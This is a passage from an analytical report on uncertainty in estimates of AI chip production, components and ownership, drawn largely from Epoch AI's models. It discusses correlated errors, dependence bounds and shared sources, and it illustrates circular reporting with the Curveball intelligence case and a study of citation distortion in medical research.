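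Reusing a table of quarterly estimates can understate the uncertainty in an annual total, as Huawei's entries show. The H100-equivalent figures for the Ascend 910B are identical in all four quarters of 2024 and include fractions that disappear when the figures are multiplied by four. Epoch AI evidently made one annual estimate and divided it. Adding the ends of the quarterly intervals recovers the annual interval, 109,000 to 184,000 H100-equivalents. A simulation that sampled the four quarters independently would give about 125,000 to 163,000, an interval half as wide, without using any new information.

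Epoch AI publishes a separate interval for Huawei's total, which for 2024 is 130,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing it with the annual intervals for the 910B and 910C gives a correlation of around 0.4 between the two products. But the total is rounded to the nearest 10,000, and the rounding alone allows correlations from about 0.15 to 0.7. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 0.2, and zero is also possible because of rounding, so the method needs unrounded totals.

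Epoch AI's *Records* would be a better place to apply this test, because it lists both quarterly and cumulative tables for chip ownership. A result of exactly 1 would still be ambiguous, because building the cumulative table by adding percentiles would also give 1.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is implausible that the company with the lower estimate owns more chips. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million H100-equivalents, of which company A holds 22% and company B 18%. A then has 1.76 to 2.64 million and B has 1.44 to 2.16 million. These intervals overlap, but A has more than B in every draw because both hold fixed shares of the same total. To compare the companies, the researcher has to calculate the difference within each draw and then take percentiles of those differences.

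Correlation also affects estimates of the difference between supply and demand. Epoch AI estimates a probability of around 5% that the four designers it tracks used more HBM in 2025 than the total supply, which is impossible and would mean the estimates are wrong. If that figure assumes independent errors of equal size in supply and demand, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce it to 1%, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to 9%.

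Researchers who use one model's output in another can avoid much of this problem by passing on the individual draws instead of the intervals. If draw 317 has a high H100 price, the next model should use the chip counts from draw 317 for every quarter and every owner.

### Building dependence into a simulation

The simplest way to make inputs move together is to give them a shared random factor, which does in a simulation what a separate input for the common error does in the formula. In the log-normal price formula, the modeller replaces each quarter's z with

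z = √r × c + √(1 − r) × e

where c is a bell-curve number drawn once for all quarters and e is another drawn afresh for each quarter. The z values then have correlation r. At r = 0.6, the weights on c and e are 0.77 and 0.63. The method covers only the common causes that the modeller has thought of.

In *A Distribution-Free Approach to Inducing Rank Correlation Among Input Variables*, Iman and Conover (1982) proposed reordering draws that the modeller has already made. Rank correlation measures whether high values of one input tend to occur with high values of another, based only on the order of the values. Suppose a simulation has drawn 2024 prices of 26, 31, 28, 29 and 25 thousand dollars, and 2025 prices of 24, 23, 29, 26 and 27. Reordering the second list to 24, 29, 26, 27, 23 pairs the highest price in one year with the highest in the other, the second highest with the second highest,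 and so on, which gives a rank correlation of 1. For a weaker correlation, the modeller generates two sets of random scores with roughly the desired correlation and arranges each list to follow the order of one set. Reordering leaves the distribution of each year's prices unchanged.

A single correlation does not determine how often extreme errors coincide. Suppose the errors in two price estimates jointly follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a rank correlation of 0.6. When one price is above its 95th percentile, the other is too in about a third of cases. Suppose instead that the estimates have a 60% chance of coming from the same analyst report, which makes them equally far off, and a 40% chance of being unrelated. The rank correlation is still 0.6, but when one price is above its 95th percentile, the other is too in 62% of cases. Iman and Conover's method, with its usual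 bell-curve scores, would reproduce the first pattern.

A copula describes the whole pattern of dependence between inputs as a joint distribution of their percentiles, which the modeller combines with the separate distribution of each input. The Gaussian copula has the dependence of correlated bell curves. With a correlation of 0.6, if one input is above its 95th percentile, the other has about a 31% chance of being above its own. That chance falls to about 19% at the 99th percentile and approaches zero further out. In a t copula with the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, a setting that makes joint extremes common, the chance levels off at about 37%.

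Choosing between copulas is difficult because chip researchers have only a handful of company disclosures to compare their errors with, whereas banks can fit copulas to thousands of days of market prices. Epoch AI acknowledges that even the ranges of single inputs in its model of AI developers' computing power involve some guesswork, and an elaborate copula would add more. A specific scenario in the shared factor is probably better, such as a 5% chance that large customers received an undisclosed 20% discount for two years. Inputs then reach extreme values together for a stated reason, and a critic can dispute the 5% or the 20%.

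### Bounds for unknown dependence

Sometimes a researcher has an interval for each entry but can't defend any assumption about how the errors are related. Even then, the separate probabilities limit the joint one, as the mathematician Maurice Fréchet showed. If two events each have a probability of 97.5%, the probability that both happen is at least 95%, because each has a 2.5% chance of failing and the chance that at least one fails is therefore at most 5%.

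This gives a limit on a sum. If two chip counts each stay below their 97.5th percentile with a probability of 97.5%, their total stays below the sum of those two percentiles at least 95% of the time. The 5% can also be divided unequally. Makarov (1981), in *Estimates for the Distribution Function of a Sum of Two Random Variables When the Marginal Distributions Are Fixed*, derived the best possible bounds of this kind. For two counts X and Y with continuous distributions, the highest possible 95th percentile of the total is

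the minimum of q_X(1 − a) + q_Y(1 − b), over all a and b that add up to 5%

where q_X(p) is the value that X stays below with probability p. For the B200 and B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the 95th percentiles in Epoch AI's table are 404,000 and 638,000. Treating both counts as log-normal gives the following totals:

| Dependence between the two counts | 95th percentile of the total |
|---|---|
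| Independent | 1.00 million |
| Fully correlated | 1.04 million |
| Worst possible | 1.07 million |

The total's 95th percentile can be higher than the middle row, which is the sum of the two 95th percentiles and which many people would take to be the worst case. Under full correlation, the total exceeds 1.07 million in only 2.5% of cases. In the worst arrangement, it reaches at least 1.07 million in 5% of cases, because the B300 count is at its most extreme whenever the B200 count is only just in its top 5%, and vice versa. Running the simulation with correlations of −1, 0 and +1 would never produce this arrangement.

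For bell curves and log-normal counts the excess is small, but it can be large when the risk is a rare, hidden quantity. Suppose two chip designers each have a 4% chance of having shipped 100,000 chips that outsiders don't know about. The 95th percentile of hidden shipments is zero for each designer, so the sum of the two percentiles is also zero. If the designers are independent, the chance that at least one has hidden shipments is 7.8%, and the 95th percentile of their combined hidden shipments is 100,000 chips. If they are fully correlated, the combined 95th percentile is zero, because the chance of any hidden shipments is still 4%. Assuming full correlation is therefore the least cautious choice here.

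*Dependence in Probabilistic Modeling, Dempster-Shafer Theory, and Probability Bounds Analysis*, a 2004 report by Ferson and colleagues for Sandia National Laboratories, reviews how to carry such bounds through a longer calculation and how partial knowledge about dependence can tighten them. That knowledge is often available in a chip model. The B200 and B300 compete for the same Blackwell revenue, so their counts are unlikely to both be extremely high, and the 1.07 million figure is more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.

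The bounds are most useful when a conclusion holds anywhere within them. If a country declares fewer chips than the lower bound, no assumption about how the entries are related can explain the difference. Either the declaration or at least one entry's interval must be wrong.

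## Where revenue, packaging and memory estimates share assumptions

To choose a correlation or a shared factor, a researcher has to know which inputs share a provenance, the chain of sources leading back to whoever first measured, stated or guessed a figure. Epoch AI's model of chip components is a good one to trace because it combines revenue, packaging and memory and documents most of its inputs. It covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

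The demand side of the model starts from Epoch AI's own chip counts and inherits their errors, while the supply side comes mostly from industry reports.

### From chips to wafers and memory

Epoch AI converts chips into components with three formulas:

CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

logic wafers = chips / (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

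Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work. It appears in all three formulas because the processor and memory in a failed package are usually lost too. An error in the yield has little effect, since Epoch AI estimates it at 95–99% for most chips and somewhat lower for Blackwell. If the true yield were 94% instead of 97%, all three results would rise by about 3%.

The number of chips matters much more. Suppose a researcher infers from Nvidia's revenue that it sold a million B300s, each with 288 GB of HBM. If 15 packages fit on a wafer, 95% of them work and HBM costs $15 per gigabyte, the formulas give 70,000 CoWoS wafers and $4.5 billion of HBM. If Nvidia's average selling price was really 10% lower than the researcher assumed, the same revenue came from 1.11 million chips, which need 78,000 wafers and $5.1 billion of HBM. Both original estimates were too low by the same proportion,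 so comparing them would not expose the mistake.

A researcher who gets the product mix wrong by attributing B300 revenue to the H200 will overestimate the number of chips but underestimate the memory they need. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's 2025 price ranges, $3 billion buys about 117,000 H200s with 16.5 million GB of memory in total, or 70,000 B300s with 20 million GB.

The split between the H100 and H200 hardly affects the estimated chip count, because Epoch AI gives them a single price range. But the H100 has 80 GB of memory and the H200 has 141 GB, so 680,000 chips need 54 million GB if they are all H100s and 96 million GB if they are all H200s. Checking memory can therefore reveal a wrong split that counting packages would not. The mix also affects computing capacity. When Epoch AI revised its TPU model, the estimated number of chips rose by only 5% but the estimated capacity rose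 by 36%, mostly because newer versions took over faster than Epoch AI had assumed.

Some of the demand comes from unsold inventory. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of it, or about $16 billion, to GPUs. That is a large amount compared with the $52.1 billion that all four designers spent on components in 2025. Accountants record inventory at production cost, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in it by dividing by an estimated cost per chip instead of a selling price. An error in the selling price therefore affects the estimate of chips Nvidia sold but not the estimate of chips it still held.

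The inventory calculation links the packaging and memory estimates differently, through the price of HBM, and an error in that price can push them in opposite directions. Memory accounted for 60% of component spending in 2025. If HBM costs 10% more than a researcher assumes, a chip costs about 6% more to make, and inventory of the same value contains almost 6% fewer chips. The packaging demand from inventory is then almost 6% lower, while the spending on HBM in inventory is about 4% higher.

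Epoch AI also applies its formulas to the H20s that Nvidia could no longer sell to China after April 2025. Dividing a $1.9 billion write-down by the estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as outside reports. This supports the cost estimates, unless those reports were also based on the write-down.

### Where the supply figures come from

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI takes estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between:

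| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Sources that Epoch AI names |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | SemiWiki |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | SemiWiki |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | SemiWiki and TrendForce |
| 2026 | 90,000 to 110,000 | SemiWiki and DigiTimes |

SemiWiki is a semiconductor website, and TrendForce and DigiTimes are Taiwanese firms that publish market research and news. All four ranges appear in one forum post by Nenni, *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. The post dates from late 2024 and appears to reproduce a newsletter called SEMI Vision. Nenni marks the 2025 and 2026 figures as estimates, so the range for the end of 2025 was a forecast a year ahead, although TrendForce may have supported it later.

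Such forecasts have a poor record. In 2023, DigiTimes expected about 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) relayed a JPMorgan forecast of 28,000 to 30,000. The later figure of 35,000 to 40,000 is almost twice the first forecast and about 30% above the second. By comparison, the range for the end of 2025 extends only 7% either side of its midpoint.

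Other forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly higher. DIGITIMES expected TSMC to exceed 65,000 wafers a month, but SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) reported a TrendForce forecast of 75,000 to 80,000. TechPowerUp covered a report that gave 80,000. If capacity reached 80,000 by then instead of 70,000, total 2025 supply would be about 9% larger.

For memory, Epoch AI relies on Micron, which put the total market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI treats Goldman Sachs's estimate of $36 billion for 2025 as corroboration. The bank may have done its own research, or its analysts may have started from Micron's public statements.

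To divide the annual totals into quarters, Epoch AI uses

global HBM market = one company's HBM revenue / its share of the HBM market

SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, said HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024. Micron has given partial figures, such as HBM revenue of more than $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm.

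This calculation uses less separate evidence than it seems to. A market share is a company's revenue divided by a market total, so dividing the same revenue by Counterpoint's share gives back Counterpoint's total. The company's revenue adds information only where it differs from what Counterpoint assumed. The quarterly estimates add up to $18.4 billion and $35.1 billion, close to Micron's totals, but Epoch AI checked them against those totals while constructing the estimates, so the match does not confirm either source.

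### A map of the shared inputs

The table shows where each input enters the estimates. "Via chip counts" means that an error in the input changes the estimated number of chips sold, and therefore the estimated demand for components.

| Input and origin | Revenue route | Packaging route | Memory route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and comments on product mix, from chip sellers | Direct | Via chip counts | Via chip counts |
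| Chip prices, from analysts and the press | Direct | Via chip counts | Via chip counts |
| HBM price per gigabyte, from analysts and the press | Prices of the H200, B300 and TPUs | Via inventory | Direct |
| Packaging yield, from analysts | None stated | Direct | Direct |
| Delay of eight weeks between packaging and sale | None | Direct | Direct |
| CoWoS capacity, from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes | None stated | Supply | None |
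| Reports on how TSMC allocates packaging capacity | Price of TPUs | Outside check | None |
| HBM market, from Micron, SK Hynix and Counterpoint | None | None | Supply |

Epoch AI documents these overlaps in its own methodologies. For example, no one publishes the price of Google's TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates their production cost from the prices of logic wafers, memory and packaging, then adds the profit margin of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. A revenue-based TPU count therefore depends on memory and packaging data. If memory makes up 60% of the cost, as it does for the four designers together, a 10% error in the HBM price changes the estimated TPU price by 6%. Packaging makes up about 16%, so a 10% error in its price changes the estimate by less than 2%.

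The link is weaker for Nvidia, because a 10% error in the HBM price would change the B300's estimated price by only about 1.3%, and memory cost is one of several clues Epoch AI uses to estimate the B300's premium.

SemiAnalysis is a source for several of the chip prices, including those of the H100 and the GB200 servers. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* estimates shipments, prices, packaging and memory together. Its analysts count chips from component supply and again from shipments, then reconcile the two counts. Customers benefit from this consistency, but the reconciled figures are no longer separate evidence. A researcher who takes a chip price from SemiAnalysis and checks the resulting count against the company's packaging figures may be checking one part of the model against another.

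Other overlaps are only suspected. A DIGITIMES report covers chip shipments, CoWoS capacity and each customer's bookings. According to TrendForce, JPMorgan converted packaging capacity directly into a 2023 forecast of 4.1 to 4.2 million H100s for 2024. A more recent JPMorgan forecast, reposted on iTiger, covers Nvidia's packaging allocation, product mix, memory delays and shipments. Analysts who work with these figures together could easily adjust a packaging figure to fit Nvidia's revenue, but none of these publications shows that they did. Suspected overlaps are also harder to trace because the same report can reach a researcher through several outlets.

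### What agreement with outside estimates shows

Epoch AI compares its results with those of banks and research firms, and writes that convergence between "independently derived estimates" increases confidence in them. Besides JPMorgan and TrendForce, it uses figures from Global Semi Research. Most of the matches are close:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JPMorgan) |
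| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JPMorgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JPMorgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JPMorgan, all of Broadcom) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research), 96,000 (JPMorgan, all of Broadcom) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM spending, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM spending, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |

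Epoch AI's and JPMorgan's wafer figures for Nvidia in 2024 are within 3% of each other. This match would be strong evidence if JPMorgan had counted Nvidia's orders at TSMC without using Nvidia's revenue. In that case, if Epoch AI had set Nvidia's prices 20% too high, its wafer figure would probably have been well below JPMorgan's. But Epoch AI acknowledges that JPMorgan does not publish its method, so readers cannot tell whether the two figures are independent.

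The size of the gap between two estimates depends only on the errors they do not share. If both have the same standard deviation u and their correlation is r, then

standard deviation of the difference = u × √(2(1 − r))

If each wafer estimate has a standard error of 10% and the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 14%, and the chance of a match as close as 187,000 and 192,000 is about 15%. If the estimates share most of their error, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to about 6% and the chance of such a match roughly doubles, to 32%. A close match still limits how large their separate errors can be, but not the error they share.

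Two errors can also cancel before the comparison. If Epoch AI had overestimated both the number of Nvidia chips and the number of packages per wafer by 10%, its wafer figure would be the same and would still match JPMorgan's.

Even the 187,000 is less certain than it appears in the comparison. Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia used 53.4% of the CoWoS supply in 2024. Interpolating between the year-end capacities gives a supply of roughly 320,000 wafers, so Nvidia would have used about 170,000 wafers, or 11% below JPMorgan's estimate. The two Nvidia figures may cover slightly different periods, since the model moves demand back to the quarter in which TSMC packaged the chips.

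Epoch AI takes its supply estimate from SemiWiki's capacity figures. It divides AMD's demand by that supply to get a share of 8.6%, and notes that this matches SemiWiki's 8%. It does the same for Google, where both shares are 13%. Nenni gives SemiWiki's customer shares in the same post as the capacity figures, and he assigns the 13% to Broadcom, which makes chips for Meta as well as Google.

These shares could still match if SemiWiki's capacity figure were wrong. If the true capacity was 20% higher, and SEMI Vision calculated AMD's share by dividing AMD's wafers by the same capacity figure, both shares would be too high by the same proportion and would still agree. The comparison might provide some evidence about AMD's wafers, but it cannot confirm the capacity. For Nvidia, Nenni gives 63% and Epoch AI about 59%, which match reasonably well but have the same limitation.

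Analysts disagree more about how many CoWoS wafers Nvidia will get in 2026. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report of 800,000 to 850,000 booked wafers, whereas the JPMorgan forecast on iTiger gives 700,000. Bookings are not quite the same as expected allocations, but the 14–21% gap suggests how uncertain such figures are.

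Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* covers a Morgan Stanley forecast of 535,000 wafers for Nvidia, which Epoch AI's comparison does not include. Tom's Hardware does not specify whether these are packaging or logic wafers, so a direct comparison isn't possible. But the forecast is much higher than both of Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia in 2025: 377,000 packaging wafers and, going by Nvidia's share of supply, fewer than 300,000 logic wafers. A complete comparison would have to explain the difference.

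### The balance check

Epoch AI estimates a probability of about 0% that the four designers used more CoWoS in 2025 than existed, compared with 5% for HBM. It takes the two figures as a sign that the gap between supply and demand is real.

These probabilities depend on the size of the errors and the gap between demand and supply. At the median, the four designers used 87% of the CoWoS supply and 90% of the HBM supply. If the errors are log-normal, a 5% chance of exceeding the HBM supply implies a combined standard deviation of about 6.4% for demand and supply. For CoWoS, a probability that rounds to 0% implies one below about 5.4%.

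That is very precise for such a long chain of estimates. A single quarter's count of H100s and H200s has a standard deviation of almost 10%, even before adding uncertainty about components or supply. Errors across chips and quarters must largely cancel to bring the uncertainty in the total down to 5% or 6%. In an earlier version of the model, Epoch AI sampled each parameter independently in every draw, which made such cancellation more likely. It is unclear from the current methodology whether Epoch AI still does this.

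Sampling parameters independently ignores correlations between their errors. A researcher who overestimates the price of one HBM generation may well overestimate the next, and one who overestimates Hopper prices may do the same for Blackwell.

As an illustration, suppose demand consists of 12 equal entries, each with an error of 10%, and the supply has an independent error of 5%. The probability of an impossible result then depends heavily on the correlation between the entries:

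| Correlation between demand entries | Probability that demand exceeds CoWoS supply | Probability that demand exceeds HBM supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 | 11% | 17% |

The top row is close to what Epoch AI reports. An impossible result is several times more likely with a correlation of 0.6, which a common annual price would produce for the H100 and H200. The check therefore leaves more room for error than 0% and 5% suggest, though this doesn't mean the chip counts are wrong.

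The test cannot detect an error shared by the demand and supply estimates. If an analyst's optimism about Nvidia raises the estimates of both shipments and packaging capacity, their ratio can stay at 87% even when both are 20% too high.

The balance check can help rule out chip counts that are too high, but not counts that are too low. The chips' true memory demand would reach the supply if it were 11% higher than the median estimate, and their packaging demand would do so if it were 15% higher. If the designers had sold only half as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, the model would pass the check even more easily.

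The ceiling is not entirely firm either, because Epoch AI's estimate of packaging supply covers only TSMC. DIGITIMES expected two other packaging companies, Amkor and ASE, to have a combined capacity of 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, about a quarter of TSMC's. If they packaged some of the four designers' chips, demand could exceed TSMC's capacity without contradiction.

Timing assumptions also affect how close estimated demand comes to the supply limit. In the earlier version, which treated manufacturing delays and inventory differently, the four designers used over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the current version, their quarterly share reaches 99% for CoWoS in early 2025 and 97% for HBM at the end of the year. Epoch AI warns that these quarterly estimates are fragile and has more confidence in the annual results.

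### What the "Other" row can hide

Epoch AI's "Other" row contains the supply that the four designers did not use. It combines chips from companies the model does not track, idle capacity, stocks held by suppliers and errors in the model. Epoch AI says readers should treat the row as a rough remainder, not a measure of spare capacity.

The remainder is a small share of the whole market but is large relative to the quantities that matter to an agreement. For 2025, it contains about 10% of the HBM supply, or $3.5 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, that is enough memory for about 800,000 B300s. The packaging remainder is about 84,000 wafers, slightly more than Google used for all its TPUs that year. An undercount of Nvidia's chips would increase the remainder in the same way as secret production by a company that the model does not track.

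A small percentage error in the supply estimate causes a larger percentage error in the remainder. Epoch AI estimates an HBM supply of $7.5 billion and a remainder of $2.65 billion for the fourth quarter of 2024. If the true supply was 10% smaller, the remainder was $1.9 billion, or 28% smaller.

Epoch AI plausibly attributes much of that quarter's remainder to Chinese companies stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month. Those stacks would be worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion if each held 16 GB, or $2.0 to $2.5 billion if each held 24 GB, which would account for almost the entire remainder. The remainder fell to $940 million in the following quarter, which fits this explanation.

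The timing supports the stockpiling explanation more than the percentages do. Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of the HBM supply at 64–68% throughout 2024, so the remainder was about a third of the market in every quarter. The dollar value of that remainder grew in the last quarter mainly because the estimated market grew by half. That growth depends on the quarterly supply figures, the figures Epoch AI trusts least.

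The row also shows a remainder of zero, instead of a negative number, when estimated demand is higher than the median supply. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a zero means that the designers used all the supply or that the model counted more components than existed.

### Estimates of who owns the chips

Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership start from the same sales counts. For the large cloud companies, it multiplies Nvidia's total sales outside China by each company's estimated share of Nvidia's data centre revenue. An error in the estimate of Nvidia's average price therefore affects all these companies' counts alike.

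Estimates of each owner's share also have a common source. Analysts at Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue and Meta for 9.3%. The research firm Omdia estimated chip purchases in 2024, including 485,000 by Microsoft and 224,000 by Meta. Epoch AI combines these estimates and adjusts the 2025 shares to fit Nvidia's statements, including one that large cloud providers made up about 50% of data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2025. A misleading statement by Nvidia, or a wrong guess about which companies it meant, would distort the estimates for several owners at once.

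The statements fix the total for a group, which also makes errors in the owners' shares negatively correlated, like errors in the revenue shares of chip models.

Epoch AI scales Omdia's figures to match Bloomberg's. This keeps the proportions between companies but discards Omdia's information about the total, which could have provided a separate check. Omdia's unscaled estimates for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle add up to 1.2 million chips, or 45% of the 2.67 million H100s and H200s that Epoch AI counts for 2024. That share is somewhat below the 50–60% of data centre revenue that Epoch AI infers for these five companies.

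Capital expenditure provides more independent evidence, since the buyers report it. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips. This comparison checks the estimate of Meta's spending, but not the number of chips Meta received.

Adding up each owner's chips does not test the total either. Epoch AI assigns all chips without an identified owner to a remainder, so the sum always equals the sales estimate.

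### The pairs closest to independent

In the component model, packaging demand and memory demand are the least independent pair because both depend on the same chip counts, packaging yield and production timing. To get separate evidence, a researcher has to estimate the number of chips from component supply, without using the revenue-based counts.

Of the three routes, Nvidia's revenue and the memory makers' revenue are probably the closest to independent. Different companies report them, and a mistake about Nvidia's selling prices does not change what SK Hynix or Micron earned. The two routes still share assumptions about product mix, and the HBM price has a small effect on the estimated price of the B300. Comparing them is also imprecise. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, a $35 billion market corresponds to 1.75 to 3.5 billion GB, enough for 6 to 12 million B300s. Better evidence on memory prices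 would improve this check more than another analyst's estimate of Nvidia's shipments.

Estimates based on Nvidia's revenue and on TSMC's packaging capacity could be just as independent, because counting wafers requires no selling price. In practice, the capacity figures come from analysts who often forecast Nvidia's shipments too. Physical evidence would help separate the two estimates. For example, Nenni cites an estimate that the floor area of TSMC's new Tainan plant could support 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. That estimate does not depend on Nvidia's revenue, although TSMC will not use the whole plant for CoWoS. For TPUs, neither packaging nor memory is a fully separate check, because both already help determine the price.

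Counts of installed chips share even fewer assumptions with the revenue estimate. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and neither number depends on a chip price. The power-based estimate of the chips CoreWeave added in 2025 uses the sales data mainly for the mix of chip models. Epoch AI estimates the holdings of Elon Musk's company xAI from evidence about its data centres. Together, the two companies own less than a tenth of Nvidia's computing capacity, so their counts can test the method on individual owners but cannot confirm the world total.

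## How one report comes to look like several

Epoch AI documents most of the assumptions that its chip models share. An overlap is harder to find when publishers repeat a figure without naming its original source. Suppose a research firm tells its clients that a company made 450,000 chips. A newspaper reports that "analysts estimate" 450,000, and a bank uses the newspaper's number in its own forecast and attributes it to industry sources. A researcher who collects estimates then finds three that agree, although only one firm tried to count the chips.

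Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when such a claim returns to its originator as apparent confirmation. In the example, the research firm might see the bank's forecast, decide that its own count was right and narrow its margin of error. In a citation cascade, authors repeat a claim because others have repeated it, whether or not it returns to its source. Either way, the repetitions cannot reduce the error in the original count.

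Nobody in this chain has to be dishonest. The newspaper may have promised not to name the research firm, and the bank may not know where the newspaper got its number.

### The Iraqi source "Curveball"

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. A US commission found that the agencies' conclusion rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

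Curveball was a chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. That service questioned him but refused to let American officials do so. It passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of US military intelligence that handles human sources. Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. It saw its role as passing on information and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could judge whether his descriptions were technically plausible, but not whether he had seen what he described.

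In December 2000, analysts attributed the claim to "a single source" and added that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001, CIA analysts drew on Curveball's reports to conclude that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. By July 2002, the agencies were attributing the information to "defectors", and in the October 2002 estimate they cited "multiple sensitive sources". These summaries, which senior officials read, no longer linked the claim to Curveball.

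Four sources reported on the mobile facilities, but three of them contributed only one report each, and about 97% of the reports came from Curveball. In May 2002, American officials judged one of the other three, a man associated with an Iraqi exile group, to be a fabricator. Defense HUMINT sent out a warning about him but did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember that the warning existed. By July they were using the report again. Another source took back his claims in 2003. Investigators found no evidence that the exile group had coached Curveball, so these were probably separate unreliable reports and not copies of one story.

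Foreign support for Curveball was also weaker than it looked. A December 2002 CIA memorandum listed several foreign services among those that judged him credible. At least one service that officially supported his reporting was itself getting its information from him, so its endorsement could not confirm what he said. It had told the CIA in April that it was not convinced he was wholly reliable.

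Wide circulation made officials less likely to check. In autumn 2002, a representative of the service that handled Curveball warned a CIA division chief that the source might be a fabricator. The division chief passed the warning on but did not think it very important, because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the United Nations illustrations of the mobile laboratories and described an accident that he said had killed 12 people in one of them. The Los Angeles Times reported that Curveball was the main source for both. Travel records later showed that Curveball was not in Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

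The clearest circular step came after the invasion, when troops found two trailers and CIA analysts took them as evidence of the mobile weapons programme Curveball had described. Shown photographs of the trailers, Curveball identified components like those in his account. This seemed to confirm his claims, even though those claims had led analysts to see the trailers as laboratories. Investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen, and the CIA withdrew his reports in 2004.

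The agencies had some independent evidence. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The images did not depend on Curveball, so they deserved more weight than several of the endorsements.

### A belief that grew through citation

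Scientists publish their sources, so others can trace how a claim spreads among them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres.

Greenberg searched a large medical database and read 766 papers that might mention the subject. He found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules, which cited one another 675 times to support statements about the belief. He classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and each paper by whether it contained experimental data on the question. He then ranked the papers with a method like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages from the links between them.

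Ten of the papers contained the most important experimental data. Four of them supported the belief, all from the same laboratory, and two of those four probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six papers weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. A tissue sample typically contains thousands of muscle fibres, but 28 of the patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer.

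Later authors largely ignored the contrary results. Of 214 citations to the ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. The same laboratory produced those four and two of the neglected papers, so this was not a matter of trusting one laboratory over another. One of those two papers was never cited again in this context by the laboratory's own members, although they cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

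The claim spread mostly through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next. If fifty papers cite a review that cites four experiments, there are 200 paths from those papers to the data, but still only four experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, while there were only 28 critical ones. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

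The claim also changed as it passed from paper to paper. One experiment had found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirmation, and over the next ten years those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation paths. Several authors stated as fact that the protein accumulates before other abnormalities appear, but the papers they cited had only suggested it. Nine of the 37 citations for this point were to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

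To test how much the selective citation mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who supported the belief also cited the contrary results available to them. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities. The study does not show that the belief was false, because Greenberg did no experiments on the disease. Its results also depend on how he interpreted the papers, though a colleague checked 17% of them, including all those with experimental data. He examined only one belief, so the study cannot show how common such cascades are.

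Estimates of chip production are more vulnerable in that their sources can be harder to trace. A medical paper normally lists its references, whereas a press report about chips may attribute a number to "people familiar with the matter" or to an analyst's note that only clients can read.

### The estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips

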